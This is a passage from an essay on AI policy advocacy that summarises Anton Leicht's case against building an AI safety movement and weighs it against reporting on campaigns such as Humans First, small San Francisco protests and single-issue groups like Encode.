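Carry-over would need many people to keep pressing for years, and so usually some kind of movement. Anton Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), argues that building one would do more harm than good. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, has several reasons:

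- **Changing demands:** Experts keep changing their minds about which rules would help, because the technology keeps changing. A movement built around stopping at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would be stuck with a useless demand today.
- **No visible progress:** Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people died. Nobody can see the risk of extinction fall.
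- **Capture:** Opposition to big corporations, or worry about jobs and the environment, would bring in most of the members and could take over the movement.
- **Suspicion:** Politicians take public anger seriously when it looks spontaneous. If wealthy donors organise it, opponents can dismiss even the part that is genuine.
- **Damage to experts:** Opponents would blame researchers and policy specialists for the movement's worst behaviour.

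Advocates hope that people who join a movement because of jobs will come to care about superintelligence, but Leicht expects capture, where the movement ends up being about jobs. He also thinks a vague demand lets politicians off too easily, since many laws would satisfy people who "want AI regulation" without making advanced AI safer. Trippenbach and colleagues accept his advice not to build a movement narrowly focused on AI safety, and propose organising around everyday harms instead. That reduces the problem of changing demands but makes capture more likely.

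His prediction about suspicion has partly come true. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* describes Humans First, a conservative campaign that began among effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that has supported much AI safety work. Some of Trump's allies wondered whether the campaign was a front for wealthy interests. Still, more than 60 figures loyal to Trump, including Steve Bannon, signed its May 2026 letter asking Trump to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before release.

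Leicht's argument assumes that there is already enough public support and that a movement could spoil it. His example is the Senate's 99 to 1 vote in 2025 against a ban on state AI laws, which he credits partly to pressure that looked genuine. But support in polls hasn't been enough to make politicians act, since 89% of the public wants a law they haven't passed. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues the opposite, that the movement needs many more ordinary people. It describes a San Francisco protest whose entire crowd could have fitted into a couple of train carriages, which is too few people for politicians to fear much from ignoring them.

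People who want different things from AI policy are also hard to unite. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes Hollywood writers on strike over AI, towns fighting data centres and researchers writing about superintelligence as largely unconnected. One researcher interviewed for the article thought the groups might find a common aim if they met regularly, but many others were sceptical.

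Leicht would rather have separate organisations that each represent one group, such as workers, artists or young people. He praises Encode, a youth advocacy organisation that has made progress by working on laws against sexual abuse images of children. Such organisations would also largely avoid the honesty objection, because a union that campaigns on AI and jobs does care most about jobs. But for the same reason, it may stop campaigning once employers offer its members a good deal, even if nobody has learned to control advanced AI.
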